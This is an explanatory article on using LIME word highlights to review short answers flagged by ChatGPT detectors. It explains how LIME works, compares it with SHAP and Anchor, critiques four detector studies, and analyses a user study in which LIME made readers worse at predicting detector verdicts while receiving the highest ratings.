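# LIME word highlights for reviewing short ChatGPT answers: what readers gain and what the method cannot show

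## How LIME turns a decision about an answer into highlighted words

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single decision by a machine-learning model. It runs the model on many altered copies of one input, records how the output changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. For a text, the simple model is a list of words with weights, and software usually highlights the words with the largest weights in colour in the original passage. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, six years before ChatGPT appeared, for classifiers of any kind. Researchers have since applied it to detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text.

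Teachers, moderators, editors and others who review short written answers might use such highlights. A detector might give a hundred-word reply to a medical question a score of 0.90 for "machine". The score may well be right, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check or to discuss with the person who handed the answer in. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, a University of Vienna study that used answers of 50 to 150 words, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) argue that a verdict alone is insufficient where a wrong decision affects people, as it would in academia. Whether highlighted words can supply the missing reasons depends largely on what the reviewer is trying to find out.

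### Three questions about the same answer

Readers can ask three different questions about an answer. The first is whether ChatGPT wrote it. The second is whether it is correct, which depends on the facts of medicine, history, or whatever subject it covers. Knowing who wrote an answer doesn't settle whether it is correct, because a machine-written reply may be accurate throughout and a person can write nonsense in a human voice. The third question is what verdict the detector will return on the text, which matters a lot in the research even though it sounds artificial at first.

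A reviewer who could predict every verdict would know the detector thoroughly, including its mistakes. But if the detector were wrong about one answer in ten, a reviewer who agreed with all its verdicts would also misjudge authorship one time in ten, and would have learned nothing about whether the medical advice is sound. An experiment in which highlights help people with one of these tasks, whether predicting verdicts, judging authorship or assessing the advice, is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

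### What LIME explains is the detector

A detector takes in a text and returns a number, typically between 0 and 1, which its users read as the probability that a language model wrote the text. A cutoff, say 0.5, turns the number into a verdict. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that LIME needs a real-valued output even when the classifier's users see only a label, so it fits its simple model to the probability behind the label. LIME is called "model-agnostic" because it needs no access to the detector's internals or training data, only the means to run the detector a few thousand times.

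ChatGPT takes no part in any of this. Attaching LIME to a detector involves no call to the chat model, and the highlights would come out in the same way if a person had written the answer and the detector had got it wrong. A highlighted "however" means that the detector's score tends to fall when "however" is missing. It does not mean that ChatGPT favours the word, still less that the sentence around it is false. (Researchers have also applied LIME to chat models directly, which is a different exercise with a different output to explain.)

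The original LIME paper promoted the method by showing that it can reveal when a classifier relies on words unrelated to its subject. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen in training. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have no connection with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to the dataset. The highlights were useful as evidence that the classifier was unreliable, but a reader who took them as facts about atheists would have been misled.

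That example is an easy case for LIME, though, because anyone can see that "Host" is irrelevant to religion. Few people know as surely which words should matter when a program distinguishes ChatGPT's prose from a person's, so a reviewer has less to check the highlights against.

### From the answer to the highlights

LIME starts by splitting the text into words. By default, it splits at any character other than a letter, digit or underscore, according to the official software documentation, *lime package*. Punctuation therefore gets no score of its own, even if a detector responds strongly to it. The software also treats all occurrences of a word as one item by default. If "the" appears nine times, LIME removes or keeps all nine together and gives them a single shared weight.

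LIME next makes altered copies of the answer, called perturbations. For each copy, it draws a random number between one and the number of distinct words in the answer, then deletes that many words at random. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by one of the method's developers, shows copies of the sentence "I hate this movie", including "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". The average copy of an answer with 100 distinct words loses about half of them, and some copies lose nearly all. Most of the copies are broken English, and LIME learns about the detector from how it behaves on them.

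Deleting words also moves their neighbours together, which matters for models that use word order, including the language models inside most current detectors. For such models, the documentation recommends a different setting, which treats each occurrence of a word separately and replaces deleted words with a placeholder. Schoenegger and colleagues, for instance, used the detector's own mask token as the placeholder.

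The software then runs the detector on every copy, 5,000 by default, and stores the scores. One explanation takes 50 seconds if the detector takes a hundredth of a second per text, and well over an hour if it takes a full second, so people often use fewer copies. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes LIME with 1,000 copies.

LIME gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, because a copy missing a few words is better evidence about the original answer than one missing most of them. The "local" in LIME's name refers to this weighting. The distance depends only on the share of distinct words removed. With the default settings, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of about 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. LIME chooses the number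 of deletions at random from the whole range, so copies missing a tenth of their words or less hold only about a fifth of the total weight. The explanation therefore mostly reflects how the detector handles texts with more words missing, which is a wider neighbourhood than "local" suggests.

LIME then fits the simple model, called a local surrogate because it stands in for the detector near this one answer. The surrogate is a weighted sum, which adds a fixed amount, or weight, to a constant for each word present. A list of a hundred weights would not be readable, so LIME limits the number of words, by default to ten. The reviewer sees those ten words highlighted, with one colour for positive weights, which push the score towards "machine", and another for negative weights, which push it towards "human". The strength of the colour can vary with the size of the weight.

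### The formula

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the answer under review and f is the detector, so f(x) is the answer's "machine" score. G is the family of simple models that LIME can use, and g is one of them. πₓ measures how close an altered copy is to x. The loss, L, measures how badly g matches f on copies near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" means the g that makes the expression in brackets smallest, and that g is the explanation, ξ(x). The formula thus trades accuracy against readability. A simple model with more words would usually match the detector better, but the list would be too long to take in.

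For text the authors fill in the parts as follows.

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies. Each copy has two forms: z is the text that goes into the detector, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which of the original words are still there. The term in the bracket is the surrogate's error on that copy. Squaring makes large errors count for more, and the factor πₓ(z) makes errors on nearby copies count for more. The surrogate is g(z′) = w · z′, which adds up the weights w of the words that are present (the software also adds a constant). The closeness factor is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the cosine distance between the original and the copy, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the factor shrinks as that distance grows. Ω is zero if at most K words have nonzero weights and infinity otherwise, so it sets a hard limit of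 K words on the list.

No fast method finds the best K words exactly. The paper's method approximates them by selecting K words with the lasso, a type of regression that forces most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. When the software has to show more than six words, as it does by default, it instead fits all the words once and keeps those with the largest weights. It then fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

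### Three words, eight copies

An answer with three words, A, B and C, has only eight possible copies, so there is no need to draw any at random. In this example, every copy has the same weight to keep the arithmetic simple. The middle column of the table shows the detector's scores, and the right column shows the fitted surrogate's scores.

| Words present | Detector's "machine" score | Surrogate's score |
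|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.8875 |
| A, B | 0.85 | 0.8375 |
| A, C | 0.80 | 0.8125 |
| B, C | 0.50 | 0.5125 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.7625 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.4625 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.4375 |
| none | 0.40 | 0.3875 |

When every combination of words appears once and all copies count equally, the least-squares weight of a word is the average score of the copies that contain it minus the average score of the copies that don't. The four copies with A average 0.825 and the four without it average 0.45, so A's weight is 0.375. For B the averages are 0.675 and 0.60, which gives 0.075, and for C they are 0.6625 and 0.6125, which gives 0.05. The constant is 0.3875. On screen, A would have a strong "machine" colour and B and C a faint one. With a limit of one word, only A would be highlighted.

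The surrogate is a good imitation here, missing every score by just 0.0125, but its weights are easy to misread. Deleting A from the answer lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.50, a fall of 0.40, while A's weight is 0.375. They differ because the weight is an average over copies, including copies in which B or C had already been removed. The mismatch is proportionally larger for B, which adds 0.10 when A is present and 0.05 when A is absent, but has a single weight of 0.075.

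Changing how LIME weights closeness also changes the numbers, even when the detector and the answer stay the same. If the same eight copies get the weights that LIME's default kernel would assign, the three results become roughly 0.39, 0.09 and 0.05. B's result rises because copies that still contain A now count for more.

The effect is small in this toy case, but it can be larger. Mardaoui and Garreau recomputed the weight of one word, "came", in a real document for different kernel widths. On their scale, where the default is 0.25, the word counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. When a reviewer sees a word in the "machine" colour, that colour depends on a setting that most users don't change.

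The same paper proves that LIME's weights are sensible for very simple classifiers. With a linear model, a word's weight approximates the model's coefficient for that word multiplied by a measure of how frequent the word is in the text and how rare it is elsewhere. With small decision trees, the words that decide the outcome get large weights. The paper also proves that the weights stabilize as the number of copies grows, but the number the proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling an answer's vocabulary multiplies the required number by about 500. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer copies are surely enough in practice. The theory covers classifiers that work from word counts, so it does not apply to a detector built on a language model.

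Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no short weighted sum that describes it well. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result. The software measures this fit with R², the share of the variation in the detector's scores that the surrogate reproduces. In the three-word example, R² would be above 0.99. Readers cannot tell from the highlights alone whether it was 0.99 or 0.30.

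### SHAP and Anchor

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of methods that score the words of an input. Some delete one word at a time, some trace gradients or attention weights inside the model, and others, like LIME, fit a local surrogate. Two alternatives to LIME matter most for detectors because they can also work without access to the detector's internals.

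*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores words using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts with an empty text, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. A word's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders. In the example's six orders, B adds 0.10 in the three where it joins after A and 0.05 in the three where it joins before A, so its value is 0.075. A and C get 0.375 and 0.05. These values match LIME's equal-weight results by coincidence, since the two calculations can disagree when all three words have a joint effect beyond that of the pairs. SHAP guarantees that the empty text's score plus the word values equals the full text's score, which here is 0.90 (0.40 plus 0.50). LIME doesn't guarantee this, and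 its surrogate gives 0.8875. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression can produce SHAP values if it weights the copies differently, with the most weight on copies that are almost complete or almost empty. Long texts have too many combinations to try, so in practice SHAP also relies on approximations.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replace the word weights of LIME, which they had introduced two years earlier, with a rule. They do so because a reader cannot tell which other texts a LIME explanation applies to. For example, when a program rates the sentiment of "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader may wrongly carry that over to a sentence with "not good". The corresponding anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", because the program will almost always return "positive" if both are present. A set of words is an anchor if altered copies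 that keep those words get the original verdict with at least a chosen probability, which is 0.95 in the paper. Among the rules that pass, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage, the share of altered copies to which it applies. It builds the rule one word at a time, testing candidates on fresh copies. In the three-word example, with a cutoff of 0.5, "A is present" is enough, because all four copies with A score at least 0.75. This rule covers half of the eight copies, but it leaves out B and C, so a reader cannot see that they also affected the score slightly.

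### How to judge an explanation

Researchers have had to judge explanations on separate criteria, because an explanation can meet one and fail another.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the explained model responds to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it should be a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and so must be inaccurate somewhere. It is hard to measure because nobody knows what a large model actually responds to. One approach is to test explanations on models simple enough to read directly. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words, though such simple models did not need explaining. Another approach is to delete the top-scoring words and see whether the model's decision changes. A close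 fit between surrogate and detector, as in the three-word example, is called fidelity, a narrower term. It covers only the altered copies, so it does not show how the detector treats ordinary prose.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Most readers have some idea of what ChatGPT sounds like, so a display that highlights "furthermore" and "it is important to note" will look right to them even if the detector was responding to something else. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one.

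They also warn against inferring faithfulness from good results, using an invented system as an example. It highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong. Users soon notice that highlighted punctuation goes with wrong outputs, and they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights shows how the model reached its output. Sun uses the term "utility" for how much an explanation helps people reach their goal, which is a separate property from faithfulness.

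Stability is the extent to which explanations agree across repeated runs and small changes to the text. LIME can be unstable because each run draws new random copies unless the user fixes the random seed, so the top ten words may differ from one run to the next. Schoenegger and colleagues divide stability into parts and test each separately. Consistency is agreement between runs on the same text. Continuity is agreement between similar texts that get the same verdict. Contrastivity requires that explanations differ when two similar texts get different verdicts. These properties do not establish faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the opening word would be perfectly consistent.

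In forward simulation, participants try to predict a model's decisions before and after they see explanations, and researchers measure the change in their accuracy. If participants saw highlights on the text they had to judge, the colours could reveal the detector's decision, so the Vienna experiment showed them explanations for one set of answers and tested them on another. Because participants are predicting the detector's decisions, they can score well by learning its errors. The score doesn't measure whether they could identify ChatGPT's writing unaided or catch a false statement in it.

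Finally, perceived usefulness is how helpful people say an explanation was. Researchers collect it with rating scales, which are much easier to run than a before-and-after test. Ratings and tests measure different things, since people can feel that they understand a detector better while their predictions of its decisions stay the same or get worse.

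## Detectors of short ChatGPT text that show their reasons as highlights

Researchers began adding explanations to ChatGPT detectors within weeks of the chatbot's release in November 2022. They mostly used SHAP or LIME and, as Schoenegger and colleagues pointed out in 2024, did not verify the quality of the explanations. The papers on four such systems from 2023 to 2025 report no tests with readers, so what they conclude from the explanations rests on the researchers' own reading of them. When Schoenegger and colleagues ran a test with readers, LIME made people worse at predicting the detector's verdicts.

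### Restaurant reviews, January 2023

Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023), in *ChatGPT or Human?*, chose restaurant reviews because websites rarely verify them and fake ones can cost a business money. They wanted texts of no more than two sentences, although some of the ChatGPT reviews they print are longer. They took the human reviews from a public dataset of 1,000 and removed those with fewer than 11 words. They collected 395 ChatGPT reviews using custom prompts, such as a request for a two-line review of a restaurant with some good aspects. They made a second set by having ChatGPT rephrase each human review.

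They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, further on these reviews to use as their detector. It classified 98% of texts correctly when the ChatGPT reviews came from custom requests, but only 79% when they were rephrasings. A simpler method, which flags text that an older language model can easily predict, was correct for 84% and 69%. The researchers noted that rephrasing is the easier way to produce fake reviews in bulk, because nobody has to invent the requests.

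For each verdict, Mitrović and colleagues drew a SHAP chart of the words and their scores. "We", "me" and "our" pushed the score towards "human", as did "felt sick", "hate" and "sucks". "Incredibly polite", "waitstaff" and "knowledgeable" pushed it towards "ChatGPT". From a selection of these charts and their own reading of the reviews, they concluded that ChatGPT writes politely and impersonally, uses unusual words, leaves out specific details and typically expresses no feelings. They added that it avoids personal pronouns.

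The paper's own examples don't fit that last claim. All four of the printed reviews that ChatGPT wrote on request contain "I" or "my". "We" may still have been more common in the human reviews, which would be enough for a detector to treat it as a sign of human writing. But that would be a difference in frequency between two collections of restaurant reviews, and the paper treats it almost as a rule about ChatGPT. The authors were partly aware of the problem, since they called their explanations "data dependent" and wrote that ChatGPT is impersonal "unless, of course, asked to" be otherwise.

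### LIME highlights on longer texts

In *HULLMI*, Joshi, Pocker and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to eight detectors, from simple word-counting models to the pretrained language models RoBERTa and T5. They trained the detectors on web texts and on versions of such texts that GPT-3.5 had rephrased paragraph by paragraph. On held-out texts from the same collection, T5 reached 98% accuracy and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes words in order, reached 92%. On 50 texts from new sources, including tweets, recipes and film reviews, T5's accuracy fell to 88% and the LSTM's to 60%, not far above guessing.

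Their main LIME example is a short account of the Second World War by GPT-4o, which all eight detectors correctly classified as machine-written. The LSTM gave it a machine score of 0.93. LIME gave "significant" a weight of 0.29 towards "machine" and "Germany" a weight of 0.11 towards "human". People and chatbots would both mention Germany when describing that war, so the highlight presumably reflects something in the LSTM's training texts. The authors suggested that "significant" mattered because the passage used it frequently, and that it may be a stylistic marker of AI text. The word occurs twice in the condensed version they print.

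"Significant" also ranked high for most of the other detectors, but the top words for T5, the most accurate of them on the main collection, were "was" and "history". A teacher who saw T5's highlights and a colleague who saw the LSTM's would agree on the verdict but form different ideas of how ChatGPT writes.

LIME also highlighted "the" as a sign of machine writing in some samples. Joshi and colleagues considered removing such common words but kept them, reasoning that non-native speakers and careless writers may leave out articles, while language models use them correctly. They didn't test this guess. If it is right, using articles correctly would count against students who wrote their own answers.

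In *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Educational Content* (2025), Najjar, Ashqar and colleagues compared 500 Wikipedia paragraphs on computer security with 500 that ChatGPT wrote on the same subject. Before training, they removed punctuation and function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. Their best detector, which combines many decision trees, was 83% accurate on paragraphs. It was 100% accurate on whole articles, but they observed that the Wikipedia articles seemed to have kept their links and symbols, which would make the task much easier.

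LIME associated "use" and "allow" with people and "realm", "employ" and "establish" with ChatGPT. Najjar and colleagues concluded that people write more practically and ChatGPT more abstractly and formally. However, all their human texts came from Wikipedia, so the comparison is with encyclopedia prose and is weak evidence about how students write. They also argued that LIME lets educators understand why a detector flagged a text. In their example, the text behind the highlights contains phrases like "collection instruction code integrate specific Intel central processing unit", so a student might not recognise it as their own paragraph.

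*Classifying human vs. AI text with machine learning and explainable transformer models* (Masih, Afzal and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent of the four systems. The team assembled 20,000 texts, half of them from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their preferred detector, a version of RoBERTa, reached 96.1% accuracy. Its precision was 0.945, so about one in eighteen of the texts it flagged as AI-generated were human-written.

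In a human text, LIME highlighted "honestly", "never", "corsetry" and "intrigued". In a machine text about spyware, it highlighted "and", "are", "of", "to", "without" and "user". The authors took this as evidence that GPT relies on connecting words, while people use richer vocabulary. In a GPT text about spyware, SHAP also gave "without" a high machine score, but it counted "Spyware", "designed" and "collect" as human. Masih and colleagues explained that these words resemble natural human writing.

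The contrast between connecting words and rich vocabulary is open to doubt. The human texts averaged 150 words and the machine texts 67, and the two halves came largely from different sources. "People" and "electoral college" were prominent in the human half, "data" and "provide" in the machine half. A detector could therefore score well by learning to recognise the sources. The authors also write that they removed common function words during preprocessing, yet LIME highlighted those same words. They may have skipped that step for RoBERTa, but they don't say so. They also report consistent accuracy across text lengths, but they tested this on 100 texts, only 14 of which were in the two shortest groups.

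### Short answers in an online course

*Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance* (Bhushan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies the kind of text that a reviewer in education might have to judge. College students employed as tutors took a five- or six-minute lesson on motivating pupils and typed their answers. Many answers were suspiciously long and uniform, so two researchers coded 1,635 of them using shared criteria. They labelled 899 as machine-written and 506 as human, and marked the remaining 230 as uncertain because they disagreed about them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.64 for the machine label and 0.68 for the human label. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the coders.

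By that standard, GPT-4o scored 80% on 333 test answers after further training on the coded ones. A simple statistical model with 13 style features, such as sentence length and punctuation, scored 77%, and GPTZero, a widely used commercial detector, scored 70%. GPTZero mislabeled 30% of the answers that the coders considered human, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Bhushan and colleagues stress the harm of false accusations. They could not find out why GPTZero made its mistakes because its workings are secret.

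LIME seems able to fill this gap, since it needs only a detector's scores. But a reviewer who has to justify a suspicion needs a reason that the learner can respond to. One answer that GPTZero wrongly flagged was a single sentence about giving a pupil "future extrinsic motivation". If LIME had highlighted "extrinsic", the learner could have replied that the lesson was about motivation.

LIME would miss some of the coders' best clues. Some answers had quotation marks around them, which suggests that the learner had pasted them from somewhere, but LIME gives punctuation no score by default. It also examines one answer at a time, so it would not show that several began almost identically, with a line telling a pupil named Carla that math can be tough.

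The coding criteria also show how a claim about style can spread. They count "I" as a sign of human writing, and the researchers cite Mitrović and colleagues among their sources. Yet the researchers labelled the answers that began "Carla, I know math can be tough" as machine-written. A detector trained on such labels learns the coders' beliefs along with any real differences. If LIME then highlighted "I" as human, the result would look like independent confirmation of the 2023 claim, but it might only reflect the coders' belief in that claim.

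### From highlighted words to a writing style

A highlighted word supports a claim about how ChatGPT writes only if the explanation is faithful to the detector, the detector responds to authorship rather than some other difference between the human and machine texts, and the machine texts are typical of what ChatGPT produces for other people with other requests. The last two conditions can fail even if the explanation is perfectly faithful. Schoenegger and colleagues address the first, warning that unreliable explanations can create a false sense of understanding how human and machine language differ.

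Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tested whether detectors respond to authorship. They trained detectors on two large benchmark collections, using 30 measurable features of each text instead of individual words, and used SHAP to find which features mattered. The variety of parts of speech dominated in one collection, while the leading features in the other were the number of paragraphs and how far a file-compression program could shrink the text. If the detectors had found something inherent in machine writing, the rankings should have been similar. Performance also carried over poorly. One detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of machine texts caught, fell from 97 out of 100 to 67 when the team moved it from the first collection to the second.

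The paragraph count is a particular problem for short answers. In the second collection, the machine texts that the best detector correctly identified had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for the human texts it correctly identified. An answer typed into a box usually has one paragraph, whoever wrote it. On 10,000 test texts, this detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones, and the most common length among those errors was 34 words. An explanation that pointed to the single paragraph would describe the detector correctly but give a teacher no information about the student. Pudasaini and colleagues studied features of whole texts, so their results do not prove that word highlights shift in the same way between collections. The highlights probably do, because vocabulary depends so much on topic.

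There may be no typical ChatGPT text. A 2023 list of words common in ChatGPT's writing describes one version of the model answering one set of requests. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that language models can take on many personas besides their default, each with a different style. Detection also varies by model. When Pudasaini and colleagues tried newer chatbots, the detector from the first collection missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and fewer than 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The detector from the second collection missed 3% and 18%, respectively.

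### What a highlighted "of" can tell a teacher

Masih and colleagues had reason to take function words seriously. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies on them because people use them constantly and they depend less on topic than other words do. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) compares the frequencies of 27 function words in ChatGPT texts, college essays and Wikipedia entries. Each occurs at least twice per 1,000 words on average, and the most common, "the", occurs 29 times per 1,000.

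Those rates are informative over thousands of words, but a short answer contains too few. At 29 per 1,000, a person would use "the" about three times in a 100-word answer. Suppose a chatbot used it 40 times per 1,000, or four times per answer. If the word turned up at random at those rates, a person would use it four or more times in about a third of answers, and the chatbot in a little over half. Four uses of "the" would then give a teacher only weak evidence that a chatbot wrote the answer, and rarer words would usually give even less.

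LIME does not measure these rates. Its scores come from copies of the text with words removed, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words at random made texts look more human to their detectors, probably because the texts became less coherent. Deleting function words may well have a similar effect. If so, "of" would get a high machine score because removing it makes the sentence less coherent, even if ChatGPT used it no more often than people do.

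A teacher who sees "of" highlighted as a sign of machine writing therefore cannot conclude that the student used it too often, or that a person would have written the sentence differently. The student also has nothing specific to respond to, since hardly anyone can write a hundred words of English without "of".

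## A test with readers: can they predict the detector after seeing LIME?

The first tests of LIME with readers went well. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's explanations of two classifiers to people with no training in machine learning. Both classifiers sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, but one relied on header words such as "Posting". That classifier had scored higher on the usual accuracy test, yet most participants correctly judged that the other would do better on new texts. In another experiment, participants marked words that a classifier should ignore, and it did better on new texts once those words were removed. Participants could do this because they already knew which words had nothing to do with religion.

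Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used the harder test of forward simulation. LIME clearly helped participants with a model that estimated income from facts such as age and education, but it did not clearly help with one that judged whether film reviews were positive. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much the explanations had helped them.

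Schoenegger and colleagues expected detectors of machine-written text to be even harder to predict, because few readers know what such a detector might respond to. They kept Hase and Bansal's design but chose the texts differently, so that participants would have a realistic chance of learning something.

### The answers and the detectors

The answers came from a dataset that Guo and colleagues published in January 2023, which adds ChatGPT's replies to several existing collections of questions with human answers. The Vienna researchers left out two of the collections because formatting left over from the download made the human answers identifiable. The master's thesis behind the paper, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, 2024), mentions extra spaces at the ends of sentences and distinctively formatted links. The remaining answers dealt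 with finance, medicine and computer science, and 1,016 of them were 50 to 150 words long. Because explanations take so long to compute, the researchers used only 305 of these, 153 by people and 152 by ChatGPT.

They tested three detectors. Guo and colleagues had trained the most accurate one on their own dataset, which probably helped it classify 99% of the 305 answers correctly. Solaiman and colleagues' 2019 detector was trained on texts from GPT-2, a much older language model, but still classified 92% correctly. Both detectors are versions of RoBERTa.

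DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no training examples. It makes small changes to a text and uses a language model to measure how probable each version is. Machine-written text tends to lose more probability than human text does, because its original wording was already probable. A single LIME explanation requires hundreds of runs of the detector, so the researchers used a small language model and five altered versions per run instead of 100. In this reduced form, DetectGPT was 74% accurate. It flagged three human answers as machine-written and labeled 75 of the 152 ChatGPT answers as human.

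### Four rounds of reading

The participants were 36 students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, with advanced English and a background in computer science. Twenty-seven of them had never worked with explanation methods. They took part online in March and April 2024 and were paid €10 each.

In the first round, participants read 18 answers and saw the detector's verdict, its probability, and whether the verdict was correct. For each answer, they had to think of at least one feature that might have led to the verdict. In the second round, they read 18 other answers and predicted whether the detector had classified each one as "machine" or "human". Participants were told in the instructions that, if this were a game, they would earn points for predicting the detector's verdict, not for identifying the true author.

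In the third round, participants saw the first 18 answers again, now with explanations, and rated each explanation. In the fourth round, they again predicted the verdicts for the second set of 18, still without highlights. The researchers compared the scores from the second and fourth rounds.

People can apply what they learn from one answer to another only if the two have something in common. The researchers therefore matched each answer in the first set with one in the second set that had a similar explanation. They chose 18 pairs for each detector, six with similar LIME explanations, six with similar SHAP explanations, and six that shared an Anchor rule. One pair consists of ChatGPT answers on automated decision-making and predictive analytics. Even without highlights, a reader could notice that both answers start with a definition and then list industries that use the technology, including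 finance and healthcare.

Most pairs were probably less alike. On a scale where identical explanations score 1, the average similarity of LIME and SHAP explanations within a pair was between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the detector. For random pairs it was between 0.11 and 0.22. The wording overlapped even less. Partners shared 14% to 17% of their distinct words, while random pairs shared 11% or 12%. A participant who had memorised the highlighted words would often have found none of them in the partner text, so success required working out a more general pattern.

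Each participant saw explanations from one method for one detector. Twelve people saw LIME, twelve saw SHAP and twelve saw Anchor, with four people in each group assigned to each detector. In every set, the detector had labelled half of the answers "machine", so a person who guessed would be right about half the time.

### Worse predictions, better ratings

The table gives the results for each method. Accuracy is the share of the detector's verdicts that participants predicted correctly. The ratings run from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement.

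| | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.694 |
| Accuracy after explanations | 0.644 | 0.778 | 0.699 |
| Change in percentage points | −9.7 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| p-value of the change | 0.006 | 0.551 | 1.000 |
| "I understand why the detector decided this way" | 3.60 | 3.06 | 2.57 |
| "I better understand how the detector works" | 3.37 | 2.86 | 2.48 |
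| "This will help me predict the detector" | 3.31 | 2.84 | 2.51 |

The paper reports a 13.12% fall in accuracy for LIME, relative to the starting accuracy of 74.1%, which is a drop of 9.7 percentage points. Twelve people made 18 predictions each, 216 in total, so the accuracies correspond to 160 correct predictions before LIME and 139 after it. On average, each participant got nearly two more answers wrong out of 18. SHAP added five correct predictions and Anchor added one, but changes that small could easily be chance.

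LIME nevertheless received the highest ratings on all three questions. On the last question, people who had seen LIME agreed, on average, that it would help them in the next round, but they then did worse. The four people who saw LIME with Solaiman and colleagues' detector gave the highest ratings of any group, averaging 4.00 for understanding why the detector decided as it did, but their correct predictions fell from 49 to 41 out of 72.

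Ratings from a pilot with teachers or moderators would therefore be a poor reason to adopt LIME. Seeing ten coloured words can make people feel that they understand the detector, and nothing in the display would correct a misunderstanding.

### How solid is the fall?

With only twelve people per method, one or two confused participants could have changed the result a lot. It is somewhat reassuring that the drop in accuracy with LIME was not confined to one detector. Readers made eight fewer correct predictions for Solaiman and colleagues' detector, eight fewer for DetectGPT and five fewer for Guo and colleagues' detector. None of these drops is statistically significant alone, which is unsurprising with four people in each group. SHAP's small gain was less consistent. Its users made five more correct predictions for Guo and colleagues' detector, one more for Solaiman and colleagues' and one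 fewer for DetectGPT.

The p-value of 0.006 is probably too low. It comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the predictions that changed and checks whether more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The reported value would fit about 37 changes for the worse and 16 for the better. The test assumes that these changes are independent, but each participant made 18 predictions. Someone who took a highlighted "however" for a sure sign of ChatGPT would probably have repeated the mistake on several answers.

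By a rough calculation, if each person's changes had a correlation of just 0.05 with each other, a standard correction would raise the p-value to about 0.04. A correlation of 0.1 would raise it to about 0.09, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Readers cannot work out the actual correlation because the paper gives results by group, not by person. The fall is still more likely to be real than not, but the evidence is weaker than "p = 0.006" suggests.

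Fatigue is another possible cause, since participants had read 54 texts before the last round. The experiment had no group that repeated the predictions without seeing explanations in between. However, the SHAP and Anchor groups went through the same four rounds and their accuracy did not fall, so fatigue alone is an unlikely explanation.

The comparison with SHAP is also hard to interpret because the displays differed in several ways. LIME highlighted ten words, while SHAP scored every word in the answer. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this difference might partly explain why LIME did well in the ratings and badly in the test. Ten words are easier to take in, but they may leave out too much. They add that LIME's bar chart was probably more familiar to participants than SHAP's unusual plot. Each person saw only one method in its standard format, so the experiment can't separate the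 effect of the display from that of the scores. It does reflect what people would see if they installed LIME and kept its default display.

The scores may also have been worse than LIME can produce. To match SHAP's running time, the researchers used 1,000 altered copies of each answer for the two RoBERTa detectors and 500 for DetectGPT, instead of the software's default of 5,000. Schoenegger acknowledges that this arguably affected the explanations' quality, and in the automated tests the word scores varied widely between runs on the same answer. More copies would probably have made the scores steadier. But even with fewer copies, each explanation took about 30 seconds with the RoBERTa detectors and seven minutes with DetectGPT, and a teacher reviewing a whole class's answers might not be willing to wait much longer.

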